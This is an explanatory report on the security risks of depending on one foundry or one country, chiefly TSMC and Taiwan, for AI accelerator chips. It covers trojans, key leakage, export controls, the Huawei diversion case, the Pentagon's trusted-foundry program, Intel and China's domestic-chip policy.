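# Dependence on one foundry or one country for AI chips: the security risk, and what spreading manufacture and control changes

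## How AI chips are made and what has to be trusted

An AI accelerator is a large, fast chip that trains and runs AI models; Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples. Most companies that design accelerators send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms in its own factories, or fabs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all advanced accelerators. TSMC now has fabs in several countries, but its headquarters, global research center and four biggest fabs are in Taiwan, according to *Contact Information*, the directory in its annual report for 2025.

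A company or government that buys a finished accelerator can run programs on it, but cannot easily check whether the billions of transistors inside match the design. It has to trust the people who handled the design and the silicon. It also has to consider the states whose laws and officials can compel those people, their employers or their factories.

Such a buyer faces three separate harms. The first is a loss of availability, in which the chips may stop coming. TSMC warned investors in its 2024 annual report that an explosion, a fire or environmental damage at one of its fabs or its suppliers' plants could cut its capacity. A blockade or an export ban would also cut supply. The second is a loss of integrity, in which someone secretly alters the chips. This is harder to notice because the chips still arrive on time and pass their tests. The third is a loss of confidentiality, in which keys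 or designs leak. The chip still works as designed, but an outsider can copy it, study it for weaknesses or impersonate it. A remedy for one harm can worsen another. For example, a company that sends its design to a second foundry makes its supply safer but gives another company a complete copy of the design.

### Design and layout

TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell GPU, for example, on a variant of its 4 nm process, which the company counts in its 5 nm generation, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*. These labels refer to process nodes, or generations of manufacturing technology. The number was once a measurement and is now closer to a brand name, but a smaller number still means denser and more efficient circuits.

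The chip begins as code. Nvidia's engineers, in California and elsewhere, describe how data moves between small stores called registers and what operations the circuits perform on it. This description is called RTL, for register transfer level. Software then turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Few designers write every part themselves. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, a guide to hardware supply chains from a cryptocurrency research organization, gives memory controllers and clock circuits as examples of blocks that designers often license from companies such as Cadence, Synopsys and Rambus, under terms that forbid publishing the designs.

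At this stage the designer can see and change everything. This would be the easiest place for Nvidia, or someone inside it, to put a backdoor (any hidden means of access or control, in hardware, firmware or keys). Comparing the chip with its design later would not reveal the backdoor, because the design would contain it. A supplier of licensed blocks could hide something in its own block. A maker of design software could in principle alter the circuit during translation, or withdraw the license. Nvidia, Cadence and Synopsys are all American companies, so the United States has most of the legal leverage over this step.

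Designers next draw the layout, a file of the geometric shapes that the foundry will print in each layer of the chip. To do this, they need the foundry's process design kit (PDK), which contains rules on how narrow and how close together the shapes may be, models of how the transistors will behave, and small ready-made circuits that designers combine into larger ones. Each manufacturing process has its own PDK, so Samsung's fabs cannot use a layout drawn to TSMC's rules, and a designer who changes foundry has to redo much of the work.

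The designer therefore depends on the foundry well before any wafer enters a fab. *Business Activities*, a chapter of the same annual report, states that TSMC had supplied customers with around 4,000 PDKs and more than 58,000 supporting technology files by 2025. It also lists a library of around 93,000 reusable circuit blocks from TSMC and its partners. By withholding the kit, TSMC could stop a design before manufacture.

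The PDK also limits what outsiders can check. It reveals a good deal about how a fab works, so foundries share it only under secrecy agreements, which Flashbots notes also cover the layout files. Nvidia therefore could not publish Blackwell's layout for inspection even if it wanted to. A few foundries have published open PDKs that anyone can use, but only for old processes; the most advanced that Flashbots found was for 130 nm.

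Some designers hand the RTL or the netlist to an outside design house, which returns a finished layout. TSMC lists 29 partners in its alliance of design centers. A design house works on the circuit while it is still easy to read and edit, so it is at least as well placed as the foundry to insert a hidden change.

### Masks and wafers

TSMC uses the layout to make a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. The shapes on a mask differ from those in the layout even when everyone is honest, because engineers distort them to make up for the way light blurs at this scale. TSMC also runs machines that inspect masks with electron beams and repair their defects. The foundry therefore routinely alters patterns after the customer sends the file, and the customer has no simple way to tell a correction from an addition.

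The masks then go to a fab. Taiwan's large sites are in Hsinchu, Taichung and Tainan, and TSMC's first fab in Phoenix, Arizona, has made 4 nm chips since the end of 2024. Workers and machines coat a silicon wafer with light-sensitive material, project a mask's pattern onto it, and etch away or add material. They repeat this cycle for dozens of layers over several months.

*Integrity at Every Link*, a survey of hardware supply chain security by Reimann, Sisejkovic and Leupers, examines how much a foundry could do with this position. It assumes that the foundry has complete access to the final layout and works without any oversight by the design's owner. The worst the foundry could do in secret is to insert a hardware trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuit made during design or manufacture. A trojan is deliberate, unlike an ordinary defect, and is hidden from the usual tests. It might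 leak data, shut the chip down on a signal, or wear it out early.

The foundry receives shapes, not the readable RTL, so its engineers would have to work out what the shapes do before they could build a trojan for a particular function of a particular chip. Reimann and colleagues distinguish trojans that need this reverse engineering, which an attacker can trigger at will and aim precisely, from cruder ones that need no knowledge of the design. They also note that nobody has conclusively documented a hardware trojan in practice.

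Leaking a chip design takes much less skill, since anyone with the layout file can copy it. TSMC's business depends on customers believing this will not happen. It has never sold chips under its own name, so it does not compete with the 534 customers whose products it made in 2025. Its internal rules also let only authorized staff see each customer's engineering and production data. These rules restrain a dishonest employee, but they protect less against a decision by TSMC's management or against a government that can give management orders.

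The foundry can also just decline to deliver, or deliver to someone else first.

### Memory, packaging and testing

A Blackwell die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to do useful work. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three companies make nearly all of the world's supply: SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States, which does much of its memory manufacturing in Taiwan and Japan. A memory maker never sees the accelerator's design, but it could withhold the stacks, and everything the accelerator works on passes through them, including model weights. A base die at the bottom of each stack controls this flow of data. Samsung's foundry arm now makes advanced base dies, so depending on HBM can also mean depending on a foundry.

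TSMC joins processor and memory using a method it calls CoWoS. It sets the processor dies and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of very fine wiring, and mounts the assembly on a base that connects to a circuit board. The interposer carries every signal between processor and memory. A packager could add or swap a component there without understanding the processor's logic. A packager could also create a bottleneck, because finished dies can't be used until they are packaged.

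Chips are tested both before and after packaging. Testers need deep access, so designers build in modes that let test equipment read and set a chip's internal state. A tester could misuse those modes to extract secrets, or could pass bad chips and reject good ones. According to Flashbots, up to ten parties may handle a chip between the fab and the buyer. For an accelerator, many of them are contractors in Taiwan and elsewhere in Asia, and the buyer will rarely know their names.

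### Keys and delivery

Modern accelerators contain a block that holds cryptographic keys and helps verify the rest of the chip. In some systems a separate small chip does this work. Here, "security chip" means either one. Security chips make remote attestation possible, which lets a distant user check what hardware and software will handle their data. When the machine starts, the security chip examines the firmware and signs a report with a private key unique to that chip. An attestation service checks the signature against a register of public keys that the manufacturer compiled during production, and issues a certificate if they match. The user checks the certificate before sending the data. This is already in commercial use for AI. Nvidia has announced that Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes iPhone users' requests, runs on Nvidia GPUs with this kind of protection.

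The scheme fails if anyone else has the private key. That person could use it to sign a report on an ordinary computer, pass the computer off as a protected GPU, and read whatever users sent. So it matters where the key came from. In key injection, a common method, some party generates the key outside the chip and burns it in, and can keep a copy. Alternatively, the chip can make its own key from electrical noise or from tiny accidental differences between chips. If it does this only after reaching its owner, the people who handled it earlier had no key to copy.

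A trojan leaves physical evidence, however small, but inspection cannot detect a leaked key because the chip can be physically identical to one whose key is still secret. The operator of the attestation service must also be trusted, since it could issue false certificates or refuse to issue true ones. Nvidia is the operator for its own GPUs, so control of the keys returns to American jurisdiction even when every physical step took place in Asia.

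Few end users buy directly from the designer. NVIDIA's *Segment Information*, part of its filing for fiscal 2026, lists board makers, distributors and server builders among its direct customers. Many of these are Taiwanese, and NVIDIA estimates that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76 percent of its data-center revenue from Taiwan-based customers. A server builder could plant an extra component on the board or divert a shipment. After delivery, the designer still issues firmware updates, which can change what the chip does for as long as it is in service. Control over an accelerator's design files, masks, keys, testing, shipment and updates is spread over a dozen or more organizations, and the buyer never has sole control.

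### How concentrated production is

The usual measure of TSMC's position is its share of foundry revenue. The Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, in *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), puts that share at 72.5 percent for the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9 percent for Samsung and 5.4 percent for SMIC, China's largest foundry. TSMC's share is still rising slowly. It was 70.2 percent in the same quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce data cited in LaPedus's *TSMC Gains Foundry Share But Others Lose Ground*. TSMC prefers a broader measure, "Foundry 2.0", which adds packaging, testing, mask-making and firms such as Intel that make their own chips. Its share by that measure was 40 percent in 2025. Only the narrower measure describes the options available to a company that has a chip design but no fab.

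Both figures also mix old processes with new, and accelerators use only the new. A rough minimum for TSMC's share of the leading edge can be estimated from revenue. TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was close to $40.2 billion. TrendForce (2026) reports that 33 percent of TSMC's sales came from its 5 nm generation and 30 percent from 3 nm, which comes to about $25 billion. Samsung's foundry took in $3.26 billion and SMIC a little over $3 billion across all processes. Even if all of that had come from chips at 5 nm or below, TSMC would still hold about 80 percent of the foundry market at those nodes. Its real share must be well above that, because much of what both rivals sell is older technology.

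Switching to a competing accelerator does little to reduce a buyer's dependence on TSMC, since Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are all adding to the orders behind its 3 nm expansion. TrendForce describes TSMC's capacity at 5/4 nm and 3 nm as fully booked. TSMC now has rivals at the newest node. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both brought 2 nm products to market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC's customers. Those products were a laptop processor and a phone chip, each of the maker's own design. They prove that the processes work but are little evidence of whether either firm could make large accelerators for others in quantity.

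Production is even more concentrated geographically. TSMC can process roughly 17 million wafers a year, more than 13 million of them at its four big fabs in Taiwan. All seven of its advanced packaging plants are in Taiwan too, and the two it intends to build in Arizona were still plans when the annual report came out. New construction will not change this soon. On TSMC's earnings call for the third quarter of 2026, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company would build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad (transcribed in 张, 2026, *台积电法说会*).

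### One foundry or one country

For most of TSMC's history, dependence on TSMC was nearly the same as dependence on Taiwan. The two differ once TSMC builds plants abroad or a second foundry builds in Taiwan.

| | One jurisdiction | Two jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| **One foundry** | TSMC in Hsinchu and Tainan | TSMC in Taiwan and Arizona |
| **Two foundries** | Intel and TSMC in Arizona | TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea |

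A buyer who uses TSMC's plants in both Taiwan and Arizona has some protection against an earthquake or a blockade, but little against a fault or a dishonest insider at TSMC. The two sites share an owner, a process and its design kit, so a corrupted building block in the kit would appear in chips from both. If the buyer instead uses Intel and TSMC in Arizona, a dishonest engineer at one company has no control over the other, but the US government can give orders to both. A Chinese buyer who fears such an order therefore gains nothing by splitting purchases between them. Using two foundries in two countries is mostly the safest choice, although both may still buy the same machines and design software.

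More than one government can have influence over a fab. TSMC's Phoenix fab is subject to American law, but Taipei also has some influence over it through the parent company. TSMC wholly owns TSMC Arizona, and the Taiwanese government's National Development Fund holds 6.38 percent of TSMC and a seat on its board. Manufacturing in a second jurisdiction makes supply more secure, since one site can keep running if the other stops. It may also increase the risk of secret tampering, because two governments might now put pressure on the same company.

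Dependence on one foundry or one country can also differ between production steps. TSMC already makes 4 nm wafers in both Taiwan and the United States, but its advanced packaging is still done only in Taiwan. Until its Arizona packaging plants open, a wafer made in Phoenix that needs TSMC's CoWoS packaging has to be shipped to Taiwan before it can become an accelerator.

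## The case for relying on one leading foundry

Different people make four arguments for relying on one leading foundry. Leading-edge manufacture costs so much that the market tends towards one supplier anyway. A foundry that serves rival customers would ruin itself by cheating any of them. China needs the same fabs as everyone else, so it has a reason not to destroy them. Governments can also monitor a few sites more easily than many.

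### Why the leading edge concentrates

A new manufacturing process produces many defective chips at first. Engineers raise the yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work, by running wafers, working out why dies failed and adjusting the process. The foundry with the most orders runs the most wafers, so it learns fastest. Its cost per working chip falls, which brings it more orders.

Yield matters especially for accelerators because they are large. In the simplest model, defects land at random and a single defect ruins a die. If a small die has yield $Y$, a die five times its size works only if all five small areas are free of defects, so its yield is $Y^5$. Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Apple-TSMC*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the yield of a 150 mm² die on TSMC's 3 nm process above 80 percent. They think a laptop chip of about that size could reach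 70 percent or more at Intel. An accelerator die can be five times as large, and at that size, under the simple model, yields of 80 and 70 percent fall to 33 and 17 percent. Intel would then have to process about twice as many wafers as TSMC to make the same number of chips. Real accelerators have higher yields than this because designers include spare circuits and switch off damaged ones, but the gap still tends to widen with die size.

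Someone also has to pay for a fab before it sells anything, and for more than a decade that was largely Apple. In 2013, TSMC bet $10 billion on 20 nm capacity for Apple. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Apple then took more than half of each new node's output at launch until 2 nm, where they expect its share to be 48 percent. Apple's yearly spending at TSMC grew from $2 billion in 2014 to $24 billion in 2025. Nvidia has mostly used processes a node or two behind the newest, so by the time it placed its orders, Apple had already paid for much of TSMC's learning on them. Nvidia is now rich enough to finance new nodes as well.

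If Apple and Nvidia split their orders evenly between two foundries, each foundry would learn more slowly. This explains well why there is one leader, but it is a weaker argument that there can be only one. As recently as 2015, Samsung made more than 60 percent of one generation of Apple's chips. The economics also don't explain why the leader has to be in Taiwan. Kundojjala and colleagues argue that TSMC would probably never have become so dominant if Intel had accepted Apple's business.

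### The foundry's incentive to stay honest

TSMC makes chips for companies that compete with one another. If one of them caught it tampering, all the others would wonder whether their own chips had been altered. The company had revenue of $122 billion in 2025, and one of its sites, Fab 18 in Tainan, served 45 customers that year. Customers have left foundries over less serious concerns than tampering. Samsung made the processors for the first iPhones and then began selling a rival phone, and this conflict of interest was one reason Apple looked for another manufacturer.

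The threat of losing customers deters a foundry from tampering if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss that would follow, exceeds the gain. The loss could be enormous, but the chance of being caught may be small. No hardware trojan has been conclusively documented, which could mean that foundries are honest or that some trojans are too well hidden to find.

How much a foundry would lose by tampering with chips depends on whether its customers can leave. By 2020, according to Kundojjala and colleagues, Apple could no longer leave its foundry, because no other could make its chips in the volume and at the yield it needed, and moving would have meant two to three years of inferior products. A customer in that position might respond to tampering by demanding compensation and inspections while continuing to place orders. The fear of losing customers is therefore a stronger deterrent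 in a market with a credible second foundry than in one that depends on a single leading foundry.

It is weaker still against a state. The Taiwanese government's fund holds only one of the ten seats on TSMC's board, and seven directors are independent. The government therefore could not outvote the others, but it would not need to if it had the legal power to give the company an order. Taiwan has good reason to protect TSMC's reputation in peacetime, since so much of its economy depends on the company. But a government at war, or under pressure from a stronger one, might decide that altering a single batch for a single customer was worth the risk. TSMC's managers would have a commercial reason to resist such an order, but that would not give them the power to refuse it.

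An engineer bribed to tamper with chips would keep the money, while TSMC would bear nearly all of the loss. TSMC therefore has to rely on vetting, restricted access and monitoring to stop its employees from tampering, and it has a strong reason to pay for these measures. But if they failed and TSMC discovered the tampering before anyone else did, its fear of losing customers would also give it a reason to say nothing.

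### China's dependence as protection for Taiwan

Even an honest foundry could be bombed. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery, argues in *TSMC Risk* (January 2026) that China's own need for TSMC helps to prevent this. Chinese missiles, he points out, could destroy Taiwan's fabs without an invasion. If the United States alone had AI powerful enough to give it a decisive military advantage, China's best move would be to destroy the fabs that this AI depends on. If Chinese companies relied on the same fabs, an attack would hurt China too. Thompson therefore wants Nvidia to sell chips to China and TSMC to make chips for Huawei, China's leading designer of accelerators. He would also ban sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese fabs, since otherwise China could buy from TSMC while building a replacement for it.

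In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025), Ben Thompson of Stratechery argues that American policy has left China with less to lose from a war over Taiwan and the United States with more. By his account, after the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, Huawei turned to SMIC, which makes its Ascend accelerators on a 7 nm process with older lithography machines. Meanwhile, the American AI industry came to depend completely on Taiwan.

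Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes the opposite view. In an interview that Thompson quotes, Amodei compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. On this view, the chips would give China dangerous capabilities, whether or not selling them made Taiwan safer.

The two sides can read the same evidence differently. An analyst in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* expected China to take until late 2027 to make a chip as good as Nvidia's H100, five years after Nvidia did. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that Chinese foundries still struggle to make advanced chips at scale, partly because of American restrictions on equipment. Supporters of export controls can count this as success, but on Thompson's reasoning, a widening gap would give China a motive to attack. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*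 describes the wider dispute over chip exports as one about timelines, and much depends on whether decisive AI arrives before China can make enough good chips of its own.

Relying on China's dependence has two further problems. Beijing claims Taiwan on political grounds and might accept a heavy economic loss to take it. Washington could also end the arrangement at any time, as it did in 2020, so Chinese planners would be unwise to stop building their own fabs. Thompson himself is tentative about his preferred policy, and has written in Stratechery that ending the chip ban "might be a mistake".

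### When a monopolist builds too little

Thompson does not want TSMC to remain a monopoly. *TSMC Risk* is mostly about a different danger, that a company without serious rivals will build too few fabs. TSMC's capital spending fell in 2023 and 2024, while cloud companies were rushing to buy accelerators after ChatGPT's success. It rose to $41 billion in 2025, and TSMC planned $52–56 billion for 2026, though C.C. Wei said he was "very nervous" about spending even that much. A fab takes two or three years to build, so the new money would add little capacity before 2028.

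Thompson considers this caution rational. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are capital costs, which it cannot cut if orders don't arrive. If it builds too little, it loses only some extra sales, because its customers have no other supplier and will wait. The customers bear the rest of the loss. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had reported more demand for AI computing than they could meet. The shortage appears to have persisted, since TrendForce found that TSMC's 3 nm capacity was fully booked in mid-2026.

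His remedy is for the big buyers to turn Intel or Samsung into a real competitor, so that TSMC has to fear losing business. He expects any geographic spread to come this way, since companies rarely pay to insure themselves against a war that may never happen. Alternatively, large customers could keep production at TSMC and take on the risk themselves by committing to purchases years ahead, much as Apple did. That might relieve the shortage, but it would make the buyers more dependent on TSMC.

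### Whether a few sites are easier to govern

Some people who want international rules for AI see concentration as an opportunity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares chips with nuclear technology. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters have agreed to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Inspectors would therefore have fewer factories to visit, and an agreement would need fewer parties, which Belfield lists as the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

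The proposed "Secure Chips Agreement" is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that met safety and security standards, and an international agency would monitor compliance. It would start with a registry and a unique identifier for each chip, then add custody tracking and random audits. The threat of being cut off would remain effective because chips go out of date too fast for a country to rely on a stockpile for long. The rules would also cover few chips, since Belfield estimates that fewer than one chip in 400,000 is a state-of-the-art AI chip.

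A second foundry in Arizona or South Korea would do little harm to this plan, because both places are already inside the group, but a foundry outside the group would give excluded countries a way around the agreement. Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chipmaking, and that many countries might resent it as an unfair hierarchy. China in particular would see five governments, all of them American partners, deciding whether it could buy chips.

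Such an agreement would also govern where chips go, not whether they are sound. Inspectors could watch one company's fabs for tampering more closely than ten companies' fabs. But if they missed tampering at TSMC, it could affect nearly every advanced accelerator in the world.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

One case has tested the claim that a few sites are easy to watch. In October 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei accelerator and found that TSMC had made its Ascend 910B chip (Bloomberg Law, *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC*, 2024). By then, American sanctions had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei for four years.

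The order had come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. According to the House Select Committee on China (2026), Sophgo ordered roughly $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC as its own products and diverted them to Huawei. TrendForce reported that Sophgo has denied any business relationship with Huawei. Government officials told a Washington think tank that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, while the House Select Committee on China (2025) put the number at nearly three million. A year after the discovery, TechInsights also found TSMC's dies in Huawei's newer Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

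TSMC produced millions of dies for a customer it was forbidden to serve. TSMC says it alerted the US authorities promptly after receiving a suspicious order that resembled Huawei's processor. Li, in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*, places that warning after the teardown. Either way, most of the dies had probably already been made. TSMC later told investors that its position "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses its chips (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips*, 2025). A foundry knows the chip's layout and the name on the order, which in this case was misleading.

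Concentration was more useful once the diversion came to light. TSMC could stop the shipments itself, and regulators had to write rules for only a handful of foundries. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that any chip made at 16 nm or below is a restricted AI chip that needs an export license, unless an exception applies, such as when BIS has approved the designer. Before this, a front company could lie to the foundry about what a chip was and who would use it.

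But the rule depended on a license requirement from a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration stopped enforcing in May 2025. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that this had reopened the route Huawei used. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, thought the requirement could still be in force but asked BIS to say so clearly. He added that, as far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule. In August 2026, TSMC still faced a possible penalty of up to $1 billion.

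That November, BIS issued a rule that formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made chips, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule also gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the presumption when a designer is not approved. 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a Korean trade press article, that the aim is to stop Chinese companies from ordering through shell companies in third countries. The rule also affects Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging companies, because it sharply narrows a fast route they had used to handle orders from designers in third countries.

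## The case for making sensitive chips at home

A government that distrusts commercial incentives can require that its most sensitive chips be made only in fabs that are subject to its laws and whose staff it has vetted. The US Defense Department has tried this since 2004 for chips in weapons and intelligence systems. China is attempting something similar for AI accelerators, on a far larger scale.

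The Defense Science Board, which advises the US secretary of defense, made the case for this policy in its 2005 report *High Performance Microchip Supply*. It held that nobody can add trust to a chip after it leaves the fab, because neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering reliably finds alterations. Buyers therefore have to vet the people who make the chip and the place where they work.

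Besides trojans, the board worried about slight changes to the manufacturing process or the spacing of the wires, which could drastically shorten a chip's life. It also worried about leaked designs and foreign export bans. Because advanced research tends to follow production, a country that gave up its fabs would eventually lose its best process engineers too.

### The Trusted Foundry Program

The US National Security Agency once had its own chip fab, which opened in 1990 with National Semiconductor as its operator, according to *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025). By 2005 the Defense Science Board considered it obsolete and too expensive to keep up to date. A modern fab needs long runs of a few designs to pay for itself, but the Pentagon used only 1–2 percent of the world's chips, by the board's rough estimate, and needed at least 50 to 60 new critical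 designs a year.

The Pentagon therefore turned to a commercial fab for chips it could trust. In October 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy secretary of defense, called for a strategy to secure trusted chips. Under guidance issued in January 2004, the most critical military systems should use only trusted foundries for their custom chips, according to DAU's *Trusted IC Supplier Accreditation Program* (2011), a page from the Pentagon's training university. That year the Pentagon and the NSA started the Trusted Foundry Program with a contract for IBM, the only US-based company that could meet their needs at the leading edge. Under this "take or pay" contract, the government paid for an agreed amount of work whether or not it used it. A budget document from the defense secretary's office (OSD, 2006) describes ten one-year options.

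In 2006 the Pentagon also began to admit suppliers of older technology, which the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, accredits. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* defines trust as confidence gained by assessing "the integrity of the people and processes" behind a chip. A trusted source must keep an unbroken record of custody, prevent tampering, protect chips from reverse engineering and face no reasonable threat of supply disruption. NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024), a presentation at a defense industry conference, lists what a company needs to qualify, including security clearances for its buildings and staff, written custody procedures, process controls, and internal and external audits. DMEA audits the procedures and a separate security agency inspects the site, according to the trade publication I-Connect007.

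DMEA accredits designers, brokers, mask makers, packagers and testers as well as fabs, so a chip can stay with vetted companies from design to final test. But the Pentagon requires accredited suppliers only for chips designed, made or tailored for a specific military use. This requirement is its main safeguard against tampering, and it doesn't cover ordinary Nvidia GPUs, the standard hardware for AI, so the Pentagon can buy ones made in Taiwan.

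### How the Pentagon lost its leading-edge supplier

In October 2014, IBM announced plans to transfer its chip fabs to GlobalFoundries, a U.S.-based company whose main investor was Mubadala, an investment arm of the United Arab Emirates government. The transfer would make a program meant to keep foreign governments away from military chips dependent on a company owned by a foreign government.

GlobalFoundries completed its purchase of IBM's fabs in New York and Vermont in July 2015, after the US government reviewed the deal as a foreign investment. GlobalFoundries had to put the fabs into a separate American subsidiary under a special security agreement, and that subsidiary took over IBM's contract, according to the Potomac Institute's *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018).

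*Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015) presented a House subcommittee with findings from a review of the program by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The findings were mostly about supply. The Pentagon's strategy had covered keeping malicious content out of chips and protecting secrets, but not the risk of relying on one company. In August 2014 there were 63 other trusted suppliers, 15 of which could make chips, but none had IBM's leading-edge technology, and defense contractors had hardly used them. GAO found no near-term replacement for IBM. The Defense Science Board had called for urgent action ten years earlier, when the program was new.

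The Potomac Institute estimated in 2018 that the trusted contract brought in less than 2 percent of GlobalFoundries' revenue. The company had never made a profit, and either side could leave the contract each year. That same year, GlobalFoundries stopped developing processes below 12 nm. It went on making older chips for the Pentagon, but as Blessing recounts, the trusted contracts could no longer guarantee access to the most advanced ones. The Pentagon lost that guarantee because of ordinary business decisions by IBM and GlobalFoundries, not enemy action, and it was too small a customer to change those decisions.

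A government-owned fab would have avoided that problem, but a later Defense Science Board task force rejected the idea because of its capital cost, according to Circuits Assembly's *DoD Task Force Says No to Trusted Foundry*. The Potomac Institute preferred a compromise called split fabrication, in which a commercial foundry would make the transistors and a secure government plant would then add the wiring that connects them. The foundry would never hold the whole circuit, and the government could change foundries if one withdrew. The government would still have to build the wiring plant and keep it compatible with each foundry's process.

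### Porter's objection and what followed

In 2019 Lisa Porter, then the Pentagon's deputy under secretary for research and engineering, called the trusted-foundry model "outdated", partly because of performance. In *The U.S. Defense Department's New Thinking on Microelectronics Security* (Porter, 2019), she said that moving from 130 nm to 10 nm improved performance five to ten times, and argued that a military confined to old chips was not really secure.

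Her other reason came from network security. Companies had long protected their networks with a strong outer wall, which left everything inside exposed once an attacker got through. Many security engineers had since turned to "zero trust", which assumes that an attacker is already inside. Porter wanted the Pentagon to treat chips the same way, by collecting evidence about each chip throughout its life, from design checks to product tests, and using that evidence to decide how far to trust it.

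Mark Lewis, another Pentagon research official, was blunter in 2020. MilitarySpot reported that some chips from trusted foundries were two generations behind commercial ones, and Lewis said the biggest threats often came from people with security clearances "behind the guards". He also warned that a buyer with only one or two trusted sources is in trouble if those sources stop manufacturing, according to MeriTalk.

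In her proposal, Porter wanted to do without the guarded enclave but keep production in the United States. One aim of the initiative she described was to make export-controlled designs in ordinary domestic commercial fabs. She also accepted that trusted foundries at older nodes still met a need.

The Pentagon has since kept its trusted-supplier model and added evidence-based assurance to it. In 2023 it gave GlobalFoundries a ten-year contract worth $3.1 billion, the third in the series, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*. The contract covers chips at 12 nm and larger. In February 2024 the Pentagon began requiring the head of the military service or agency concerned to approve any purchase from a supplier outside the trusted list. In 2025 it issued a separate instruction that requires evidence-based assurance for chips, chiefly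 when no trusted supplier is available. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the evidence-based method works. The Department of Defense OIG's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) is restricted.

### Intel as the new home foundry

For the most advanced chips, the Pentagon hired Intel in 2021 for a program called RAMP-C, which was to open Intel's 18A process (18 angstroms, or 1.8 nm) to military and commercial designers. Intel brought in defense companies, including Boeing and Northrop Grumman, to design test chips. Intel (2026) announced in July 2026 that it had completed RAMP-C, with working prototypes of early defense products.

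Secure Enclave, a program of about $3 billion that began in 2024, is meant to move from prototypes to a dependable supply. It pays Intel to make leading-edge chips for the government in quantity. Intel's July announcement presented the program as the next step for RAMP-C's customers but gave no production figures. If Secure Enclave succeeds, the Pentagon will have a domestic source of leading-edge chips for the first time since 2018.

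The US government also became a part owner of Intel in August 2025, when it agreed to take 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion. Intel said the money was made up of $5.7 billion in subsidies awarded but not yet paid and $3.2 billion already awarded for Secure Enclave. Intel still has to deliver the secure chips. On paper, the government is a passive shareholder with no board seat or special right to information, and it must vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5 percent at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51 percent. The warrant makes it more expensive for Intel to give up its fabs, as IBM did, but it doesn't stop Intel from keeping them and ending development of new processes, as GlobalFoundries did.

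The government had more influence over Intel than these terms suggest. According to court documents described in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to mistake the offer for a negotiation. The lawyer accepted that the board could refuse but warned of consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes record that the directors found the terms unattractive, but they approved the deal two days later. A shareholder is suing over what he calls extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. The court is due to hear the case on December 10, 2026.

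A government that wants a secure supply may welcome this much influence over its foundry, but Intel's foreign customers will not. Pressing a board for shares is much easier than getting engineers to alter a chip and keep quiet about it, but the episode suggests that Washington can get a lot from Intel without a board seat.

### China's version of the same policy

China has responded to its dependence on foreign accelerators with a policy similar to the Pentagon's, but one that also covers commercial data centers. Chinese regulators have questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its H20 chip, and Tom's Hardware describes a Chinese market that is "increasingly mandated to adopt local silicon". American export controls also push Chinese companies toward domestic chips by limiting what they can buy. The AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT accelerators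 in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

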